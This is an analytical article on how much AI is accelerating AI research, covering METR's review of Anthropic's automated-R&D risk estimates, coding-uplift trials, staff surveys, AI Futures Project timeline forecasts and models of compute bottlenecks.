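METR also read the private version of that report. Brinsa describes the report's central estimate as a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

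The uncertainty is so large that the central estimate, 1.97, is effectively the same as 2. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" described that estimate accurately, but it could easily lead a reader to imagine 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

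### Trials of coding uplift

Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect than trends in a company's progress, because researchers can compare similar tasks done with and without AI. The best-known trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), gave 16 developers 246 tasks on mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for.

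AI increased the time the developers needed by 19%, which is a coding uplift of about 0.84. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and even after finishing, they believed it had reduced it by 20%.

The tools in that trial are now well over a year out of date. METR began another trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. Developers from the original group needed about 18% less time with AI, an uplift of 1.2, while new recruits needed about 4% less, an uplift of 1.04. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect.

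METR (2026) considers these estimates too low, mainly because many developers wouldn't take part if it meant working without AI. METR also explains in its progress report that some participants withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. Suppose AI makes half of a developer's tasks five times faster and doesn't help with the rest. If the developer withholds the faster half, the trial will find no uplift.

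METR thought it likely that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. However, Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's warning that the data are "only very weak evidence" of how much more. The trials also tested open-source maintainers using the AI of 2025, so they can't show how much the models of late 2026 help an Anthropic researcher test a new training method. Their most useful result for estimating that may be the gap between how much time developers thought AI saved and how much it actually saved.

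### What Anthropic's staff report

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Respondents were supposed to count only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, not extra work they took on because AI made it easy.

Anthropic expected the true uplift in March to be somewhat lower than respondents estimated, partly because they may not have thought carefully about the question. If they overestimated AI's help by the same proportion as the developers in the 2025 trial, the true figure would be about 2.7. That correction is only illustrative, because Kwa attributes part of the developers' error to inexperience with AI tools, a problem that Anthropic's staff don't have.

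"Four times as much output" is also ambiguous, since someone might complete four times as many experiments without learning four times as much from them. A research-labour uplift of 4 would mean that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff work at four times their normal speed, which Redwood Research considered very unlikely.

In late 2025, Anthropic reported lower numbers from an earlier poll, with a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3 among its heaviest users of AI (discussed by wunan on the forum LessWrong). The gap between the mean and the median suggests that a few people reported very large gains. The later poll covered research staff more widely, not just heavy users, so the rise from 2 to 4 can't be read as a simple trend.

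By October 2026, staff were reporting an average of about 12 with Anthropic's best internal model in informal Slack polls, which they answered with emoji. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer, and nobody had to explain how they reached their number.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey of how staff used its models. In May, METR (2026) objected that the survey had too small a sample, overly coarse answer options and poor framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including the survey.

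METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence. It also faulted Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The March poll of 130 people was large enough to give a fairly stable median, but a larger sample would not correct any error that most respondents shared.

### Eight times as much code

The eightfold rise in code is measured in lines merged, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or judgement. The number of lines Anthropic's engineers merged per person per day stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024. Kwa reports that it then reached 2.5 times that level in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

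Some of these lines are padding. Ten developers in METR's 2025 trial added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they were allowed to use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. Dividing the eightfold increase in Anthropic's output by 1.83 gives about 4.4 times as much code, measured at the wordiness of code written without AI. Kwa doubts that AI's wordiness explains much of the recent rise, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier.

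Even if engineers produce 4.4 times as much code, their coding uplift may be lower than 4.4, because output depends on how long they spend writing code as well as how fast they write it. If they now spend twice as many hours on code because it has become more rewarding, they need to be only 2.2 times as fast to produce that much.

The extra code may also be worth less. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic lists them as work that wouldn't have happened without AI, so they didn't save four years of human work.

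Suppose a tool for viewing a project's data would take a researcher 40 hours to write by hand but would be worth only two hours of the researcher's time. Nobody would write it by hand, but it becomes worth having if AI can write it with one hour of supervision. The coding uplift on that job is 40, although the researcher gains only one hour. Kwa says METR's staff now produce a lot of code like this, such as a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check.

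Kwa infers the uplift to research labour from the volume of code, which also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly between coding and other work. They may not if writing code with AI is more fun.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even if coding becomes faster, researchers still have to decide which experiments to run and wait for the chips to run them. Anthropic has more new ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue. Researchers may also learn less from ten quick experiments than from one good one.

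Cotra estimated how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress. Capabilities improve through more training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to provide all the acceleration. In the example in Anthropic's policy, compute and methods contribute equally, so methods would have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra used a range of two to three times for the faster improvement in methods.

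Researchers also need computing power to test new methods. Cotra assumed that it matters about as much as labour, so she squared the range to get a research-labour uplift of 4 to 9. She then raised the estimate to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work.

Cotra noted that this estimate is close to the 12 reported in the Slack polls. Both figures measure research-labour uplift, so they are comparable, but they are too uncertain for their agreement to mean much. The labour uplift is calculated by squaring the speed-up in methods, which magnifies any error in the estimate of overall progress. If compute and methods contribute equally, an overall speed-up of 1.3 requires methods to improve 1.6 times as fast, which implies a labour uplift of only 2.6. An overall speed-up of 3 requires methods to improve five times as fast, which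 implies a labour uplift of 25. Both overall speed-ups are within the range that METR considered possible.

### What uplift implies for parity

Parity requires AI alone to sustain more than 1/*u* of the present pace, where *u* is the uplift to research progress, not to coding or labour. Using the 12 from the Slack polls as *u* would set the threshold at only 8% of the present pace, which is far too low.

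A better calculation uses METR's estimates. Suppose that compute and methods each contributed one unit of progress a year before October 2025, that compute still contributes one, and that AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration. If total progress has doubled from two to four units a year, methods now contribute three. AI accounts for 1.6 of the two extra units, so methods would contribute 1.4 without it. To reach parity, AI alone would have to produce more than 1.4 of the present three units, or 47%.

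| Overall progress compared with before | Progress in methods now | Progress in methods without AI | Share AI alone must exceed for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6 | 1.12 | 70% |
| 2× | 3 | 1.4 | 47% |
| 3× | 5 | 1.8 | 36% |

The true shares may be somewhat lower. AI was already helping before October 2025, so humans alone would have made less progress in that period than the calculation assumes. They would also now face harder problems, since researchers have already used many of the easy ideas.

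These figures don't measure how much AI could do alone, which is probably well short of 47%, given METR's doubts about its unaided work. More uplift wouldn't necessarily narrow that gap. Anthropic says each of its researchers now steers far more work than before. If AI only lets people direct more experiments, it could multiply their output by ten and still produce nothing without them.

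## How forecasters estimate the dates

Forecasters can't extrapolate parity in AI research directly, because nobody can measure what AI would produce without people. Instead, they usually extrapolate something measurable, such as the length of the tasks AI completes, and judge what level of it would match the milestone. Around 2020, before AI did much useful research, forecasters such as Cotra relied on a less direct indicator, estimating when developers could afford training runs comparable in scale to the computation of a human brain.

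Some of the most detailed recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters include Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Until late 2026 they focused on Automated Coder, which is parity in coding, so research parity could come later.

### Extrapolating time horizons

Suppose AI can complete one-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and that an Automated Coder would need to do the same for tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours. The time horizon would have to double 11 times, which would take 44 months if each doubling took four months.

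Kokotajlo adopted both the one-year requirement and the four-month doubling time in April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He lowered the requirement from three years because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. If the doubling time stays at four months, requiring three years instead of one adds 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

The trend may not be steady. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the 11 doublings would take 27 months instead of 44. The horizon would become infinite after 40 months, because the doubling times (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on) sum to 40. This is more plausible than it sounds, because beyond some point extra length may add little difficulty. Someone who can manage a two-year project, for example, can probably manage a four-year one.

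In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call the method serviceable but acknowledge "huge weaknesses". Forecasters disagree strongly about how much the curve bends, and nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

The forecast date also depends on the choice of tasks. Ramez Naam found a 33-fold gap between METR's chart and OpenAI's internal data, which is about five doublings. If each doubling takes four months, switching from one set of tasks to the other moves the date by 20 months.

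### Extrapolating coding uplift

In August 2026 the project began to give coding uplift more weight than time horizons. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method tracks uplift minus 1, which is the extra output AI adds. The simplest version assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals:

months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at the milestone − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

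Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder. The extra output has to grow from 1 to 19 times what engineers would produce without AI. That takes log₂(19), or 4.25, doublings, which is about 21 months at 5 months each. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives a date in May 2028.

The other rows in this table change one of Kokotajlo's estimates at a time.

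| Assumption | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 4.25 | 34 | June 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 at the milestone | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

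Raising the target from 20 to 32 delays the milestone by only about four months. The doubling time matters much more, and forecasters have little evidence about it.

That evidence comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. The AI Futures Project reports that these gave an uplift of 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 for Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. The extra output (uplift minus 1) therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The project lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend in capabilities. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who both thought uplift was growing more slowly.

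The project argues that exaggeration by staff would distort the doubling time only if the exaggeration had grown between the surveys. However, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Small errors in the first figure also change the doubling time a lot. If the uplift in the first survey had been 1.5, the extra output would have grown only sixfold, and the same correction for Mythos Preview would give a doubling time of almost 5 months instead of 3.5.

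#### Which uplift matches the milestone

The target of 20 comes from a model, since no company has had an Automated Coder. The project's full model implies 32 in the median case. The forecasters expect the true figure to be a little lower because the model doesn't account for AI's ability to replace people at some coding tasks even if it does them less efficiently.

A tool that can't work without a person falls short of parity, even at an uplift of 100. The method therefore assumes that whatever raises uplift also makes AI less dependent on people.

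Halstead's related doubt is that AI's technical skill may improve faster than its judgement or its reliability in doing what people want. If coding needs all three and they can't substitute for one another, the slowest to improve will eventually limit uplift, and the trend will flatten.

### Extrapolating revenue

Customers pay more for AI that does more useful work, so the project also measures capability by the leading AI developer's revenue. So far, that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points models have gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster extends this relationship and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder.

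Suppose the leading company's revenue is $50 billion a year and the forecaster guesses that it must reach $1 trillion. That is 20-fold growth, which takes about 16 months if revenue grows tenfold a year. The forecasters expect growth to slow, and their median estimates of the present rate are between fivefold and sevenfold a year. At those rates, it would take 18 to 22 months.

A company's revenue is easier to check than its coding uplift, but revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power goes to serving customers instead of training models. A company could double its revenue by moving chips from research to serving customers, without its models getting any closer to replacing its engineers.

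### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model puts these trends on a common scale and adds the effect of AI on its own development. A forecast has the following steps:

1. The forecaster projects effective compute from trends in chips, research staff and software. The model also expresses this as a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the leading model stood at 161 in August and scores were rising by 15 points a year.
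2. The forecaster uses time horizons, uplift or revenue to estimate the score at which AI becomes an Automated Coder.
3. The model simulates progress towards that score. As AI takes over more coding and gains research taste, software improves faster and later gains take less time.
4. The forecaster runs the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, which gives a range of dates.

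Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each choose their own values and decide how much weight to give each of the three trends. They give the most weight to uplift.

Unlike the other two trends in this model, uplift has no target set by the forecaster. The model treats coding as a collection of tasks of varying difficulty. The present uplift and its growth rate constrain how quickly AI becomes able to do those tasks, and the model calculates when AI could do them all. Uplift grows almost exponentially while that milestone is far off, and faster as it gets close.

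In step 3, a forecaster can easily count AI's help twice. If AI is already speeding up progress, today's trend includes its contribution, and adding that contribution again gives a date that is too early. The model used to contain this error because the project treated the current rate of progress as the rate humans would achieve without AI. The error was small when AI helped little, and the project corrected it in August.

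#### Three methods with the same assumptions

In August the three trends gave similar dates for Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck by this and became slightly more confident in the forecast.

The agreement between the three versions is weaker evidence than it seems because they all use the same projection of effective compute. If that projection is wrong, all three dates are wrong in the same direction. The same few people also guessed the horizon, uplift and revenue figures that the methods depend on. They tried not to look at the results while choosing these figures, but acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing values for uplift.

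The methods use different measurements, so they could have disagreed. If estimates based on revenue had given 2040 and those based on uplift 2028, the forecasters would have had to explain the gap.

### Adding judgement

Few forecasters adopt their model's output unchanged. Lifland moves the dates later to allow for mistakes nobody has found yet, and because the model assumes that training data will improve in step with algorithms. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

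Kokotajlo also measures how fast events are progressing compared with *AI 2027*, the project's detailed scenario from April 2025, and adjusts the scenario's remaining dates accordingly. A milestone that takes 20 months to reach in the scenario would take about 27 months at 75% of the scenario's speed and 33 months at 60%. For Automated Coder, Kokotajlo got mid-2027 at 75% and early 2028 at 60%.

This check overlaps with the others because coding uplift is one of the quantities the project compares with the scenario. It also depends on real AI progress passing through the scenario's stages in the same proportions.

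Since August, the project's forecasters have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, some of them allowed for government intervention and others didn't. A forecaster who gives a date of 2027 on this basis may still expect a later date, if they think governments or companies will slow development.

### How the project's dates have moved

In an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said that the timeline of *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI when the team began writing. That median had moved later, to 2028 by publication and to the end of 2029 by August 2025. The project's forecasts have since moved earlier three times.

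| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder: median late 2029 | Automated Coder: median early 2032 | none |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: median mid-2028 | Automated Coder: median mid-2030 | none |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder: slightly earlier; Superhuman AI Researcher: 50% before 2029 | Automated Coder: slightly earlier | Automated Coder: 60% by January 2030 |
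| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher: likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher: likely in 2027 |

New results on time horizons caused much of the change in April. New models had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024, and METR's updated tests showed faster growth than the old ones. Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5. Both also brought their median dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI forward by about a year and a half.

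The milestone in the November row is harder to reach than Automated Coder and usually implies research parity. In less than three months, Kokotajlo went from giving this milestone even odds of arriving before 2029 to considering it likely in 2027, and the other two forecasters' estimates moved even further.

### The November forecast

METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimates to calculate that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

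This was a large jump from the estimates behind the August forecast. In one of those, Greenblatt estimated that AI had multiplied the productivity of research labour by 1.7. If progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, as Cotra assumes, and methods supply half of overall progress, that gain speeds up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.15. Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 would require multiplying labour productivity by almost 6.

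Lifland and colleagues applied several methods to the new evidence:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste, extending the recent rate of improvement | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift to software research per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
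| Staff's own estimates of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The research-taste method estimates when AI will match the judgement of a top human research team if it keeps improving at the recent rate. The estimate is July using a single best guess for each quantity, and September after allowing for uncertainty in those quantities. This method and the ones based on labour uplift and Anthropic's automation figures all leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. The labour-uplift date could also be too early if staff exaggerate how much AI helps them.

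The forecasters got the earliest date, February 2027, by running the August model and keeping only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times by November. A speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance in the model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. Most of the remaining simulations assume unusually good AI research taste, typically equal to a median human researcher's by September 2026. When the forecasters also required the speed-up to have been 1.2 times in May, the date moved later.

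Filtering the simulations this way treats METR's estimate as certain. Suppose a forecaster had given a speed-up this large a 4% chance, and METR's findings were ten times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it wasn't. The forecaster should then raise the chance to 29%. The chance would exceed 50% only if the findings were more than 24 times as likely. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration by a factor of only 1.3, which by the same calculation means AI multiplied the pace by about 1.2.

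The forecasters would reply that such a surprising result shows the old model was wrong, so its 4% deserves little weight. They looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. Their final forecasts also use methods other than the filtered model, most of which still give 2027.

#### Ahead of the scenario or behind it

Lifland and colleagues say that AI's effect on progress is now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, their reconstruction of the scenario doesn't reach a speed-up of 1.7 until about April 2027. Yet in August the project estimated that events were moving at only 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and that AI's uplift to research was much further behind than the other measures.

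AI's actual contribution probably didn't change that much in three months. More likely, the August figure and METR's estimate came from different evidence, and at least one of them was very inaccurate.

### Other forecasters' dates

The forecasts in this table concern different milestones, so an average of them would not be a forecast of anything.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | When made |
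|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AI research adequacy | By about 2028 | April 2026 |
| Cotra | AI research parity | About two years after adequacy | April 2026 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research (5% test) | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 | 2026 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Company goal of March 2028 | Repeated September 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster | November 2026 |
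| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Ege Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 | November 2026 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | November 2026 |

Cotra's April post gives a best guess for when each of the six milestones will arrive. Cotra expected research adequacy "in the next couple years" and thought parity could follow a couple of years later, which puts parity at around 2030. These guesses predate METR's report, which Cotra in November called the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra also wrote that a naive extrapolation from the report leads to superintelligence within a year.

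Greenblatt's figure is almost double the earlier one of about 15%. Redwood Research attributes the increase partly to rapid progress on very large software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed about half the time on such tasks that take a person years or even decades. The estimated chance of full automation rose much less than this progress would suggest, because research also includes work that is hard to check. Greenblatt also warned that these probabilities might change with more thought.

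OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a target, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company may miss it. A company can reasonably set a goal it will probably miss, so the date may not be OpenAI's median forecast.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the AI Futures Project has moved in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date a lot, so a forecaster can accept METR's report and still be unsure whether the milestone is one year away or three.

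### The case for later dates

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt that AI explains most of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR did not rule out that the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments had grown faster than usual. Using a model of Greenblatt's, Tadepalli calculates that if this computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

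Anthropic would have had good reason to increase experiment compute, because researchers who produce ideas faster can use more chips. In that case AI would still be partly responsible for the acceleration. But a company can't keep increasing the share of its chips used for experiments, since that share can't exceed 100%. A forecaster who treated the resulting burst of progress as a lasting trend would expect the milestones too early.

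Tadepalli also tests the reported uplift by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than lose its best models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. By Tadepalli's calculation, these answers imply that AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

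Those figures underestimate AI's whole contribution because OpenAI asked about going back to GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, rather than losing AI altogether. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift is higher, but not much higher. The survey is still a useful check on the polls at Anthropic because people may think more carefully about giving up colleagues than about choosing a multiple.

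Google DeepMind's recovery is a third piece of evidence. Tadepalli had stopped counting the company as a serious competitor, but its Gemini 4 models have largely closed the gap on public benchmarks. If better internal models gave Anthropic and OpenAI a large and growing advantage in research, DeepMind should have struggled to catch up. This is weaker evidence than the survey, since public models don't show how far ahead the companies' unreleased ones are.

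These arguments cast more doubt on a date of 2027 than on one within the next few years. In the simple uplift model, lowering the present uplift from 2 to 1.2 delays Automated Coder only from 2028 to 2029. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, the milestone would slip to 2040 only if uplift minus 1 doubled as slowly as once every three years or so. A forecaster who expects it that late has to argue that the trend will slow dramatically, or that even much more uplift won't let AI work alone.

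Scarce computing power and research that is hard to check are the most plausible reasons for such a slowdown. People with long timelines often argue that matching experts in fields outside AI research will also require data from those fields, which better AI research can't produce by itself. As Tadepalli points out, METR's report has no evidence on this, so a reader can accept all its findings and still expect a long gap between a Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

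Erdil's forecasts show how large that gap could be. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a conversation in which Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought these probabilities were high enough to require serious planning. Erdil's median of 2040 is for full automation, which requires far more of AI than research parity does, so it isn't evidence that Erdil expects research parity to take that long.

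### How past forecasts scored

Nobody can yet score forecasts that put research parity or an Automated Coder at a future date, but forecasters' shorter-term predictions can show whether they have tended to expect too much or too little progress.

Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Todd had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

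The main exception was leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they predicted something within six months, it was better to expect it in six to eighteen. If the same ratio applied to OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher, which was 18 months away in September 2026, the researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. But Todd's rule is based on shorter predictions and may not hold for longer ones.

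Cotra made a similar error to Todd's, with a median forecast that was too low, though the range was reasonable. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. METR's newer tests put GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, near the top of the original range.

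The scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The estimate depends on how the measures are combined. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but their predictions were specific enough for others to check.

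At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, which would delay the transition further unless automation compensated for the slowdown.

Benchmark scores are also an imperfect guide to milestones. A forecaster could be too pessimistic about mathematics tests but too optimistic about unsupervised research. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave "powerful AI" about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, the date Anthropic had predicted. METR's doubts about what Anthropic's models can contribute on their own suggest that this scepticism was justified, even though most forecasters were underestimating benchmark scores.

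Lifland's changing forecasts show how hard it is to learn from such a short record. Before *AI 2027* came out, the project's model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while Lifland's own median was 2030. In August 2026, Lifland thought 2030 looked more accurate and saw this as a reason to keep shifting the model's dates later. By November, Lifland expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, which needs research taste as well as coding skill, to arrive in 2027.

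## How remaining human tasks and scarce compute limit the speed-up

Once AI can do a researcher's job, a company could have as many researchers as its chips can run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. The estimate assumes that a researcher's working day is equivalent to about 500,000 tokens, the number that models generated per attempt in one set of AI research tests with tasks lasting up to eight hours.

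Parity alone wouldn't turn thousands of researchers into millions, because a huge number of mediocre agents might be enough to reach it. The estimate of millions assumes AI that matches expert researchers and costs no more to run than today's models, and it requires all the computing power that OpenAI uses to serve customers. Still, a company with such AI could plausibly multiply its research labour by a thousand.

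If AI gave a lab a thousand times as many researchers, its research would speed up by less than a thousand times. The new researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments, and they would often duplicate one another's work. They would also have to wait for training runs to finish and for people to do the tasks that AI still couldn't.

### Research labour and experiment compute

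Economists often use this formula for production with two inputs:

Y = (a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of research, L is research labour and K is the computing power available for experiments. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, reflects how much labour matters compared with computing power. ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0, the formula becomes Y = L^a·K^(1 − a).

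Suppose *a* is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, so the present pace is also 1. The company then adds labour but no chips. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and the pace approaches a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/ρ). With ρ = −1 the ceiling is 2, so unlimited labour could only double the pace, while with ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 32.

| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 10× labour | Pace with 1,000× labour | Ceiling |
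|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0× | 18× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2× | 32× | None |

The choice of ρ makes little difference to the speed of research if AI multiplies labour by ten or less. If AI multiplies labour by a thousand, research goes either twice or 32 times as fast, depending on ρ.

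The speed-up also depends on the weight *a*. If a company spends sensibly, each input's share of spending should roughly equal its weight. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, note that OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, which makes compute's share 59%. A fuller calculation that includes equity and counts only research staff gives about 75%, and they settle on two-thirds. That puts *a* at one-third instead of one-half, which lowers the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 7.6. Even with no ceiling (ρ = 0), a thousandfold increase in labour makes research only ten times as fast.

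### Estimates of the elasticity

According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), economists' estimates of ρ for labour and capital in other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100. One estimate for American manufacturing puts the elasticity at 0.7, which would imply a ceiling of about 6.

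There are good reasons not to rely on these figures for AI research. The studies typically covered roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, not thousandfold ones. They measured the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Bottlenecks also look weaker over longer periods, perhaps because firms need years to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise a research company in days or weeks.

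*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the only direct estimate of how easily AI companies can substitute computing power for researchers. It uses 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies responded by buying much more of it per employee, the two are probably substitutes.

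Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of 2.58 when they measured K as raw computing power. By this estimate, the speed-up has no ceiling, and a thousandfold increase in labour would make research about 330 times as fast if *a* is 0.5.

They then measured K as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. Because those models have grown so much, each of these experiments now needs far more chips than it used to. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. In theory, the elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

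Neither result is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second estimate, because it practically fixes the number of large experiments. It also means that, once they control for training compute, only changes in headcount can inform the regression.

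The first estimate is also sensitive to how the price of computing power is calculated. A different method lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, the threshold between substitutes and complements. The paper calls the results of its robustness checks qualitatively similar, but this one allows for a ceiling on the speed-up, which the main result does not.

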